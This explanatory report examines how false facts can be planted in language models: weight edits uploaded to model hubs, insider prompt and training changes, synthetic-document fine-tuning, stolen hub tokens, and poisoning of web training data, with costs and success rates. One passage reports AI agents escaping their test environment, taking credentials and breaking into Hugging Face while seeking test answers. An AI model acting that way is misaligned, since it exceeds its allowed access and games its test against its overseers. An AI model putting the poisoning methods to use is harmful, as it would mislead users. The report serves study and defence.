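On a hub with open uploads, the first two probabilities in the chain, P(enters) and P(survives filtering), can both be high. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) notes that anyone could upload a model to Hugging Face with one line of code and without validation or testing. In their 2025 position paper, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues write that hubs still do not check whether an upload results from the training its owner claims. PoisonGPT had not led to the checks of this kind that its makers wanted.

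The hub already allowed only EleutherAI's administrators to upload files under EleutherAI's name, so Mithril Security had to rely on people overlooking a missing letter in the account name. A copied model name under a different account could cause the same confusion.

An abandoned account name would be more dangerous if a hub let strangers claim it. Programs commonly fetch a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deleted the account and somebody else registered its name, a program still using the old address could fetch the new owner's file without anyone making a typing error. A program would avoid this if it required one exact version of the file and checked that it had received that version.

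An uploader doesn't have to imitate anyone to spread a false fact. The position paper describes a person who trains a model to summarise news better, adds a false fact and publishes the model. People would have a real reason to download it, and the advertised improvement could pass every test they ran.

Downloaders often change a file before they use it. Some compress the weights so that the model runs on a smaller computer, and then upload the compressed version under their own names. A false fact could in this way reach people who would never have trusted the first uploader. Others merge models by combining their weights. If someone averages an altered matrix with the original, half of the edit remains:

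(W + W') / 2 = W + ½Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

For Tarrowby Bridge, the layer would then return a value halfway between the old one and the new one. The model would give some probability to both 1934 and 1927, and the later layers would influence which got the higher probability. It wouldn't answer 1930 or 1931, because the value isn't itself a year.

A malicious file can also run harmful code on the downloader's computer, which is a different problem from a false answer.

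### What further training does to an edit

Many organisations fine-tune a downloaded model on their own material, such as customer enquiries. Cheng and colleagues tested how this affects earlier edits across 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training methods. Fine-tuning weakened the edits in most combinations, but by very different amounts.

After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 2, training with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced the edits' success rate from 86% to 76%. Training all the model's weights reduced it to 23%. In GPT-J, the same full training reduced the rate only from 99% to 98%. So neither the person who uploads an altered model nor the person who downloads it can be sure whether ordinary training will remove the false fact.

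Edits whose answers were common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than those with rare answers. Losing an edit didn't always restore the correct answer. In one case, an edit had changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and after further training the model said London. A company that trained away the false 1927 might similarly end up with another wrong year.

Researchers disagree about whether an edit survives later training that doesn't change the edited layer. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) found that edits in GPT-2 XL faded more than facts the model had learned in its original training. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, far from the edited layer, the edits lasted as well as those facts.

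Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result with Llama 2 and an editing method called AlphaEdit. Of 100 edits, 96% worked at first, and 98% worked after training that covered every layer. Training only the layers without edits left 72% working. Cheng and colleagues suggest that facts depend on several layers together, so large changes to other layers can still break an edit. The two studies used different models and editing methods, and neither result is a safe guide to newer models.

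An owner who suspects that a model has been edited can also try to undo the edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases without knowing what the edit was, though in only about 63% for Qwen2.5. Owners who know which model they meant to download can more simply download the genuine file.

### Who would run it

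An altered model changes no one's answers unless someone deploys it, however well the edit works. The number of people exposed depends on who uses the file, and can range from the pupils of one school to everyone who asks a popular app about the bridge.

Even then, the app may search the web. If it retrieves the parish history, the model will have 1934 in its context while its weights favour 1927. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models usually followed a supplied passage even when it contradicted what they had learned. Those models were unedited, and ROME tends to make a model unusually confident in the altered answer, so an edited model could follow the passage at a different rate. Still, an edit probably matters most when the model answers without searching.

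The position paper rates how vulnerable four groups are to altered models. It gives low ratings to companies that build models and specialists who adapt them, because they have the skills to choose trustworthy files. It rates people who run models themselves as more vulnerable. The most vulnerable are people who read a model's output without knowing where it came from, such as the readers of a journalist who relied on it. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how often any group has used an altered model.

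### Are weight edits a serious new risk?

The position paper argues that editing tools are free, effective and need little compute, and that their edits are hard to notice. Researchers have already used these tools to plant backdoors, bias and misinformation, and to weaken safety training. Model hubs don't verify what people upload, and the public knows little about the problem. A user who sees a wrong date is likely to blame an ordinary AI mistake, which can help the editor avoid suspicion.

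How well edits appear to work depends on the test. The paper cites ROME's success rates on GPT-2 XL, which are 99.8% overall and 88.1% for reworded questions. Yang and colleagues found much lower rates for reworded questions when they let models write freely. An unreliable edit can still do harm, because an uploader may be content to mislead half the people who ask.

Another objection is that anyone who can edit an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support this. On average, fine-tuning a single layer planted everyday falsehoods less often than ROME, but it succeeded far more often on Alpaca (78% against 45%). It also did better on long-tail falsehoods when the question used another name for the subject.

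The position paper replies that fine-tuning normally needs hundreds or thousands of examples and may damage other knowledge, whereas many edits need only one example. That is an advantage, but the one-layer fine-tuning in these experiments was also a small, targeted change. Editing tools seem to let uploaders make changes they could already make, with less effort and more precision. Restricting these tools would do little to stop a determined uploader, while checking where a file came from would help against both editing and fine-tuning.

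The other main objection is that most people use closed services such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights an outside uploader can't replace. The paper accepts this, apart from the risk of misuse by a company's own employees, but argues that some journalists and privacy-conscious organisations prefer models they can run themselves. The uploader's likely audience is therefore much smaller than that of a false web page retrieved by a major chatbot, but it may include people whose work reaches many others.

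All the malicious uses in the paper's overview come from experiments, and it documents no case outside research of a false fact planted in a widely used hub model. Chen and colleagues thought in 2024 that people might already have exploited these methods, but gave no example. The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring, because hubs weren't checking for altered facts and one wrong date looks much like any other mistake.

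## What can a developer's owners, staff and intruders change?

A developer's staff work on a model that the public already uses, while someone who uploads an altered model has to wait for people to choose it.

### Who can reach a deployed model

People inside a developer can intervene at five main points to change what its chatbot asserts. AI developers publish little about which employees hold which permissions, so the roles below are those typical of a large software company.

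| Access point | What a change there can do | Who usually has access | Usual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Alter how the model learns and from which data | Research engineers | A second engineer reviews the code |
| Post-training data | Teach the model particular answers after its main training | Fine-tuning teams and outside contractors | Data checks and sign-off for the training run |
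| Weight files | Replace the model or edit it directly | A small infrastructure team | A second person authorises access |
| Deployment | Decide which version users get | Release and operations staff | Tests and sign-off before release |
| System prompt | Add standing instructions to every conversation | Product engineers | A colleague reviews the new wording |

Some developers have published parts of their access rules. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that access to model weights required authorisation from two people. OpenAI said in 2024 that its access system could require several people to approve a request for sensitive resources.

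These commitments mainly address theft, which requires copying the weights. An engineer who wants the model to say that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927 could add documents to a fine-tuning set during ordinary work, without opening the weight file. Anthropic's 2025 policy also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop.

### Changes the owner orders

An owner doesn't have to get around any of these checks, though the law may dictate some of the model's answers. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95% of those tested. The company chooses how to train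 the model to meet that standard.

Another company can reverse such choices in an open-weight model such as R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Perplexity, an American search company, reported in *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) that R1 avoided questions on sensitive subjects or answered them with the Chinese government's talking points. Experts identified about 300 censored topics. Perplexity collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. It reported that the retrained model answered these questions without losing its reasoning ability.

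Because Perplexity had to retrain the weights, the government's line can't have come only from a filter in DeepSeek's app. But Perplexity chose the topics, the answers and the test, so its results don't show that the new version is accurate on every disputed point.

An owner can act faster through the system prompt. The New York Times reported in September 2025 on how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had adjusted its chatbot Grok. That July, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low fertility rates instead. The biggest threat is a matter of opinion, but an owner could use the same access to change a factual answer, such as a date.

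Fine-tuning a model to take a political line can also change its behaviour on questions outside the training set. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect weakened on questions further from the training topics, but the training still influenced the models' behaviour on a separate test of gender bias.

Owners also train models on documents written for training. To shape Claude's conduct, Anthropic trains it partly on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Musk said in June 2025 that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. His plan would put the owner's view of the facts into the training text.

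### Unauthorised changes at xAI and ByteDance

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this person had bypassed its normal review of prompt changes. It promised further checks, a 24-hour monitoring team and public copies of its prompts.

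Someone changed an instruction in Grok's prompt. xAI reported no change to the weights or training data, and it could undo the damage by restoring the old wording. Users noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject where it made no sense. If the prompt had only said that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927, hardly anyone would have noticed.

xAI had a similar problem in February 2025, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking for approval. This prompt planted no false statement, but by excluding sources it could change Grok's answer to a factual question. In both cases, the public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised.

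ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training tasks of a research project. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with code. ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its commercial models and said rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated.

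The intern had closer access to the weights than a prompt editor, but he allegedly disrupted the training and wasted the team's work. Neither company's case shows an insider planting a false fact in a released model's weights.

### Teaching a model a false fact

Safety researchers have tested what an insider with access to fine-tuning could do. They use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), mostly to create models with known false beliefs for experiments. They have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then continue training the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

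Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They say a model believes a fact when it behaves as though the fact were true. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with the model they mostly used and would have cost $16 with a cheaper one. These figures exclude the computing needed for training, which an insider would be taking from the employer.

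When the researchers tried smaller sets, models usually began to favour the false claim with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though more documents helped with the least plausible claims. Using many types of document hardly affected answers to direct questions but made the models much more likely to apply the false fact elsewhere. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed had little effect.

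One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues then asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hotter ovens wear out. The model used the false temperature in its reasoning, although the question didn't mention it.

The trained models also mostly kept asserting the claims when challenged. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles only slightly reduced its belief. Most of the false claims survived a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Giving Qwen3-32B up to 1,200 tokens of thinking didn't consistently reduce its belief in the six claims tested.

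The result depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. In a separate test, the researchers taught 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, to distinguish true statements from false ones.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
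| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Plausible technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The Tarrowby Bridge case is much closer to the golf example, because the year 1927 doesn't contradict any general knowledge.

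A model with a persuasive system prompt also used the false facts in many tasks, but it often abandoned them when challenged. So an employee who can edit only the prompt might change the model's first answer but not what it says after the user objects.

Direct weight edits did worst, but the comparison probably understates what an edit could do to the bridge's date. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit to plant detailed stories with many connected claims. They note that such methods suit simple replacements, such as changing France's capital from Paris to Rome, and replacing 1934 with 1927 is that sort of change. These differences in method and task may explain why the result seems to contradict the high success rates reported for ROME, another editing method.

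The scores are also a poor estimate of how often a user would see the false claim, because a model judged which version of the facts each response favoured and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. That method is reasonable for measuring which version a model prefers. The experiments measure the adoption step in the chain of probabilities. They don't test whether an insider could get thousands of invented documents past colleagues and into the training of a model that the company releases.

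### When the belief is only on the surface

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a case where invented documents changed what models said without changing how they reacted to later training. The documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn a high score) as acceptable, and the models then described it favourably. But the models still became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to reward hack, as models without the documents can.

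Jose and Stastny conclude that the technique steers a model predictably when it adds a new association but struggles to override an existing one. They studied an attitude rather than a date, but the distinction fits the difference between the golf and gravity claims. It also limits what an owner can expect from rewriting a model's training text. A shallow change may be enough for someone who only wants a wrong answer to a direct question.

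### One model for any false fact

SDF normally requires a new training run for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to remove that requirement in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on documents describing up to 10,000 false facts, and stated each document's fact in a marked slot in the system prompt before it. They then used the same slot to state a fact that was absent from training and asked the model about it.

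Their belief rate is

belief rate = (responses that act on the fact and never mention the slot or prompt) ÷ (all responses)

On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase raised the rate by about 0.1.

In the researchers' harder tests, when the original model went along with a false fact, its answer almost always named the prompt as the source, so the low starting figure doesn't mean that the model rejected the facts. A user who sees that attribution can at least ask who wrote the prompt. The training removed many of these attributions, and a further stage that rewarded the model for not naming its source removed more.

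If one team trained such a model for a legitimate purpose, such as safety testing, anyone able to edit the system prompt could later supply a false fact without further training. The experiment doesn't show that a company has deployed a model like this. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on two public sets of false facts.

Beliefs supplied in this way held up less well when a user pushed back than beliefs from training on a single fact. The models also tended to name the prompt as their source for events after their training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger warn that their extra training rewarded the behaviour they were measuring, so a high score may not mean that the model believes the fact in any deeper sense.

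### Would colleagues notice?

As with weight edits, general tests might not reveal the change. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, in their own models or in models trained on one false fact. A tester would have to ask about the fact itself or look for side effects.

A model trained to assert a new claim may also bring it up unprompted. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false information about an ALS drug, it mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Some models could also identify what they had recently learned. The researchers greatly reduced both effects by changing the training mix, so a careful insider might avoid leaving these signs.

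Another test asks whether things are real. Sutradhar and Roger measured the probability *p* that a model would call each of 24 real and 24 fictional things real, and calculated

separation = (average *p* for the real things) − (average *p* for the fictional things)

A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell the difference scores 0. Models trained on one false fact lost much of this ability, while the model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of it. A developer could compare each new version's score with the previous one's, although a drop would indicate a problem without identifying which fact had changed.

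According to Hershkovitz, methods for repairing a poisoned model after training are immature and costly. Returning to an earlier version is simpler, if the developer has kept one and knows when the tampering began. The developer would also have to remove the false documents, or the next training run could teach the model the same falsehoods again.

### Intruders with a hub account

An intruder who gets an employee's credentials gains the employee's access. On a model hub such as Hugging Face, the credential is often a token, a string that lets a program act for an account. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported finding 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens left in public code. It said 655 of them allowed changes, including some for the organisations behind Llama 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia models.

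With such a token, Mithril Security could have distributed PoisonGPT under EleutherAI's real name instead of a misspelt one. Lasso showed that this access existed but found no altered models.

After an intrusion in 2024 into Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, Hugging Face removed access tokens shared by whole organisations and improved its detection of leaked ones, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

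A more serious intrusion followed between July 11 and 13, 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI reported that the agents obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An agent also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform.

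The agents' access could therefore have let them change some hosted material. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in July they could also have changed Hugging Face's private source code. In May, agents had used other people's exposed tokens to create a new repository on the hub, though OpenAI has not linked that episode to the July break-in.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said the company had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. The statement about models is weaker, because the company could find no evidence of tampering without checking every file. It also covers only public material, and Hugging Face published it three days after the intrusion ended, while still assessing whether the agents had reached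 customers' data.

The investigators did have a detailed record. The daily totals in Hugging Face's later timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an account on Philipp Dubach's website. OpenAI's summary of what the agents obtained also mentions no altered model.

The agents also had no apparent reason to change one. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test OpenAI had set them, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Someone who wanted to plant false facts might have used the same access differently.

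Control of the hub is also changing through a legal sale. The Next Web reported that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, confirmed on September 3, 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open. The hub's owner can set the rules for uploads, remove files and choose which models to promote. Nvidia publishes its own models, so it has a commercial interest in those choices.

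Nvidia will also control the servers that hold other developers' weights, though there is no sign that it plans to alter the weights. If a developer published each file's cryptographic fingerprint on its own website, downloaders could detect a replaced file.

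## Which websites can get into the training data?

Someone who wants to plant a false fact in a model's weights may not need a job at the developer or a stolen password, because developers collect most of their training text from the open web. Many start with Common Crawl, a public archive. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. A page in the archive must still pass several steps before a model is trained on it.

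### From a published page to a training set

| Step | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Text appears on a website | The site owner, and anyone the site allows to comment or edit |
| Discovery | A crawler finds the page through links or a sitemap, which lists a site's pages | The site owner, who can publish a sitemap or tell crawlers to stay away, and the crawl operator |
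| Capture | The crawler stores the page's code | The crawl operator, and whoever designed the page |
| Text extraction | Software discards menus and layout and keeps the main text | The developer or dataset maker |
| Language and quality filters | Software discards pages in unwanted languages and pages that look like junk | The developer or dataset maker |
| Removal of duplicates | Software keeps one copy of repeated text | The developer or dataset maker |
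| Mixing | The developer decides how much of each source to train on | The developer |

A stranger who leaves a comment controls only the first step, and only part of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would get through the rest. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short planted questions and answers. They then processed the copies with the software behind Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. Their estimate covers the first two factors in the chain of probabilities for retraining:

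P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The filters caused the second-largest loss, after the shortage of pages with comments. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language check, and 47.1% of the pages that passed that check also passed a quality classifier, so about 5.5% passed all three filters (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055). Removing duplicates made no difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, because the filters score whole pages and a short comment hardly changes the score.

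The result, 0.13%, is the chance for a page picked at random, and most pages have no comments. For a page that does have them, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. A blog comment falsely claiming that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927 would therefore have about a 4% chance of entering this dataset, if it stays up until Common Crawl captures the page. The true chance may be lower, because a saved page doesn't show every defence a site has against automated comments.

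Little of a modern dataset comes from Wikipedia. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, compared with 97% from Common Crawl, although a developer can give a small, trusted source more weight by training on it several times. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than the whole of Wikipedia. This comparison is inexact because the 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the finished dataset. Reaching 0.13% would also mean commenting on every page that has comments, or about 68 million pages in a release of 2 billion.

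Advertisers have much less access than commenters. A browser normally loads an advertisement by running a script after fetching the page, but Common Crawl stores the page without running its scripts. The researchers concluded that text in such advertisements wouldn't reach the dataset.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted nonsense strings and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. A fluent sentence that gives 1927 could therefore survive rewriting.

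### Buying an address that a dataset still lists

A person can also take over a page that a dataset maker has already chosen. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images separately. If the domain name in one of those addresses expires, anyone can buy it and decide what later users download from that address.

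One such dataset, LAION-400M, lists 408 million images. The researchers sorted the available domains by cost per image and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the dataset:

408,000,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 41,000 images

That is about seven images for a cent. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of the images, or roughly 200,000. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released in August 2022, buyers could already have controlled 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

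To find out whether anyone still downloaded these old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack and found none. One domain in an older dataset had a new owner who answered every image request with an advertisement.

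The $60 figure is a poor guide to the cost of making a chatbot give the wrong year for a bridge, because the buyer of a domain could replace the images but not the captions. A text archive such as Common Crawl also stores the pages themselves, so a new owner can't alter a copy already in it. But if the parish lets its domain lapse and somebody else puts 1927 on the site, the next crawl will store that version under an address that used to be reliable.

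Six datasets, including LAION-400M, responded by publishing a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each image. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. But websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures, which changes their hashes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

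### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's rules forbid crawling the live site, so developers download snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is on a page when the software copies it stays in that snapshot, even if an editor corrects the article minutes later.

In 2022, Wikimedia's software copied the English articles twice a month in a fixed order, taking nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict an article's turn to within about an hour on average. Someone who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change, and someone who edits too late misses the snapshot. The researchers estimated the share of edits that would succeed as

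share = average over articles of [P(no one undoes the edit before the snapshot) × 1(the edit is in time)]

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 otherwise. About 32% of the corrections in the researchers' data came more than an hour after the edit. The estimate fell to 6.5% of articles because they counted an edit only if it was made before the earliest likely snapshot time and stayed up until the latest likely one.

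They describe that figure as conservative because it allows only one attempt per article. But they also assume that Wikipedia doesn't limit how fast a person can edit or block the attacker's IP addresses, and they acknowledge that such measures would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They didn't edit any articles themselves. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate across editions was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

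For a single obscure article, the overall percentage matters less than whether anybody is watching the page. Changing a year from 1934 to 1927 doesn't look like vandalism, and if nobody corrects the change for months, the person who made it didn't need to time it.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from a badly timed edit. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. By their figures, editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot.

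Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026, the foundation reduced its snapshots from two a month to one and began publishing files from a new export system (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). An attacker now has half as many snapshots to target. But the record gives no security reason for the change, and the main file of current articles still comes from the old system, so we can't conclude that Wikimedia has fixed the timing problem.

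### Propaganda in the archive

DFRLab checked Common Crawl for material from several state-linked operations. It also tested whether one large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, could reproduce that material. A base model hasn't yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave the model the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the original.

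| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language site of the Pravda network | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 in November 2025 | Too recent to test properly |
| RT article about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 | No |
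| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Captured without the article text | No |
| Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites | Captured with their text | Almost word for word in one case |

A long, nearly exact match is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, but it doesn't show where the developer got it. Meta could have found the RT article on another site that republishes Russian state media. The 17 captures also don't mean that the model trained on 17 copies, because developers normally remove duplicates. And a base model that can finish an article about biolabs might still, after chatbot training, generate answers that call the story false.

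The Doppelgänger result shows why it matters to distinguish capture from ingestion, when a developer trains on a page. Meta runs its own filters and removes duplicates, and DFRLab reasonably concludes that an archived page won't necessarily be used in training. But a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because models are much more likely to recite text they have seen many times. Some of the 10,000 pages could have been in the training data without this test detecting them.

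Glassbridge's news pages failed at an earlier step. Its web designers accidentally kept the propaganda out of Common Crawl by using a script to fill in the articles after the page had loaded, as happens with advertisements, so the crawler stored empty pages. Glassbridge's press releases loaded normally, and Llama reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. The Pravda network, by contrast, publishes a sitemap that makes its articles easy for a crawler to find.

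The rise from 37 to 40,000 articles is evidence that the network is getting into the archive. Even if a single release contained all 40,000, they would make up about 0.002% of it, though they could still dominate a narrow subject that few others write about. DFRLab says they will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy, but it could not test this.

Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The model couldn't have learned those articles, so its failure to repeat them isn't evidence of whether Meta's filters would have excluded them. A better test would need a large base model with training data from 2025 or later, and developers seldom release such models. The chatbot audits of the network don't settle this either, because the false answers could have come from a search.

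### Traps for crawlers

Some opponents of AI deliberately serve bad material to crawlers. A crawler tarpit serves crawlers an endless maze of generated pages, which keeps them occupied. Poison Fountain, a service that began in December 2025, instead supplies text and code that read normally but contain errors. Website owners can configure their servers to send crawlers to its output.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced this material into public datasets. They found eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated content, then downloaded every copy of those pages that Common Crawl had made between January and June 2026.

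| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| The other five addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, so removing duplicates would eliminate most of them. The five failures had ordinary causes, such as a site blocking AI crawlers or using a script to load its text. Common Crawl had no record of one of the five, an independent website running Poison Fountain. The developers of the three tools ran all three successful addresses, so the study found no case of an ordinary website using one of these tools to get material into the archive.

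Zhang and colleagues at CISPA also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page. The text was gibberish in which the Red Sox played the Dutch, but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. A single page is about what the researchers would have expected. The crawl in question had captured 34 pages of the maze, and their copy of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of such pages:

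34 × 0.03 ≈ 1

So tarpit output can reach a training dataset, but this was one document among more than 443 million that the researchers searched.

### Filters that judge form

The filters were much less effective against material that reads well. The CISPA team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and had three people examine a sample. They called a document defective if it made a false factual claim, contained broken logic, or used a programming command that didn't exist or that did something else. They judged 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text defective.

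The researchers then ran the code through the public filters behind StarCoder2, a model for writing software. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Of the examined documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. This result assumes the code first gets into public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers collected code there rather than from web pages in general.

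With ordinary text, the results depended on the filters:

| Material | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The third set of filters, DCLM-baseline, rejected nearly all the genuine documentation along with Poison Fountain's text, so it did little to separate the two. FineWeb kept a far larger share of the false text than of the real manuals. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA found that the filters removed Poison Fountain's text because it was laid out like technical documentation, not because of its errors.

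These filters check a document's form, not whether it is true, because their makers designed them to remove spam, broken pages and unwanted languages from billions of documents. A tidy English paragraph that gives 1927 as the year Tarrowby Bridge opened has the same form as one that gives 1934, and no step in these pipelines compares either date with the county survey.

Checking whether text is true is hard. Carlini and colleagues discuss trusting a pairing of image and caption only if it appears on many different sites. Applied to text, this rule would keep the correct capital of France, but it could remove the bridge's true date, which only two sources give, and someone with a dozen websites could satisfy it with a false date. Graf and colleagues suggest checking where text came from instead. A developer could remove comments, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or look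 for comments that appeared between one crawl and the next. These measures would stop some falsehoods without anyone having to know the right answer, but they would also discard many honest comments.

All of this evidence comes from open datasets. Companies that sell closed models don't disclose their filters or what their crawlers fetch or store. Their filters could be stricter than the public ones, or could check for accuracy, but outsiders can't measure them. The rates above are therefore not estimates of the chance of getting a page into the training data for ChatGPT or Claude. The CISPA team also didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its study doesn't show what the errors would do to a model or how many documents it would take to change one.

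### What the people behind the pages want

A state that spreads propaganda wants a model to repeat particular claims, so its text has to reach the training data with its meaning intact. It gains little from making the model worse in general. States can also pay for distribution, and CGTN's press release shows that an ordinary paid announcement may be more effective than a network of disguised news sites. The Pravda network's pages also reach search engines, so their presence in Common Crawl doesn't prove that anyone planned to influence training.

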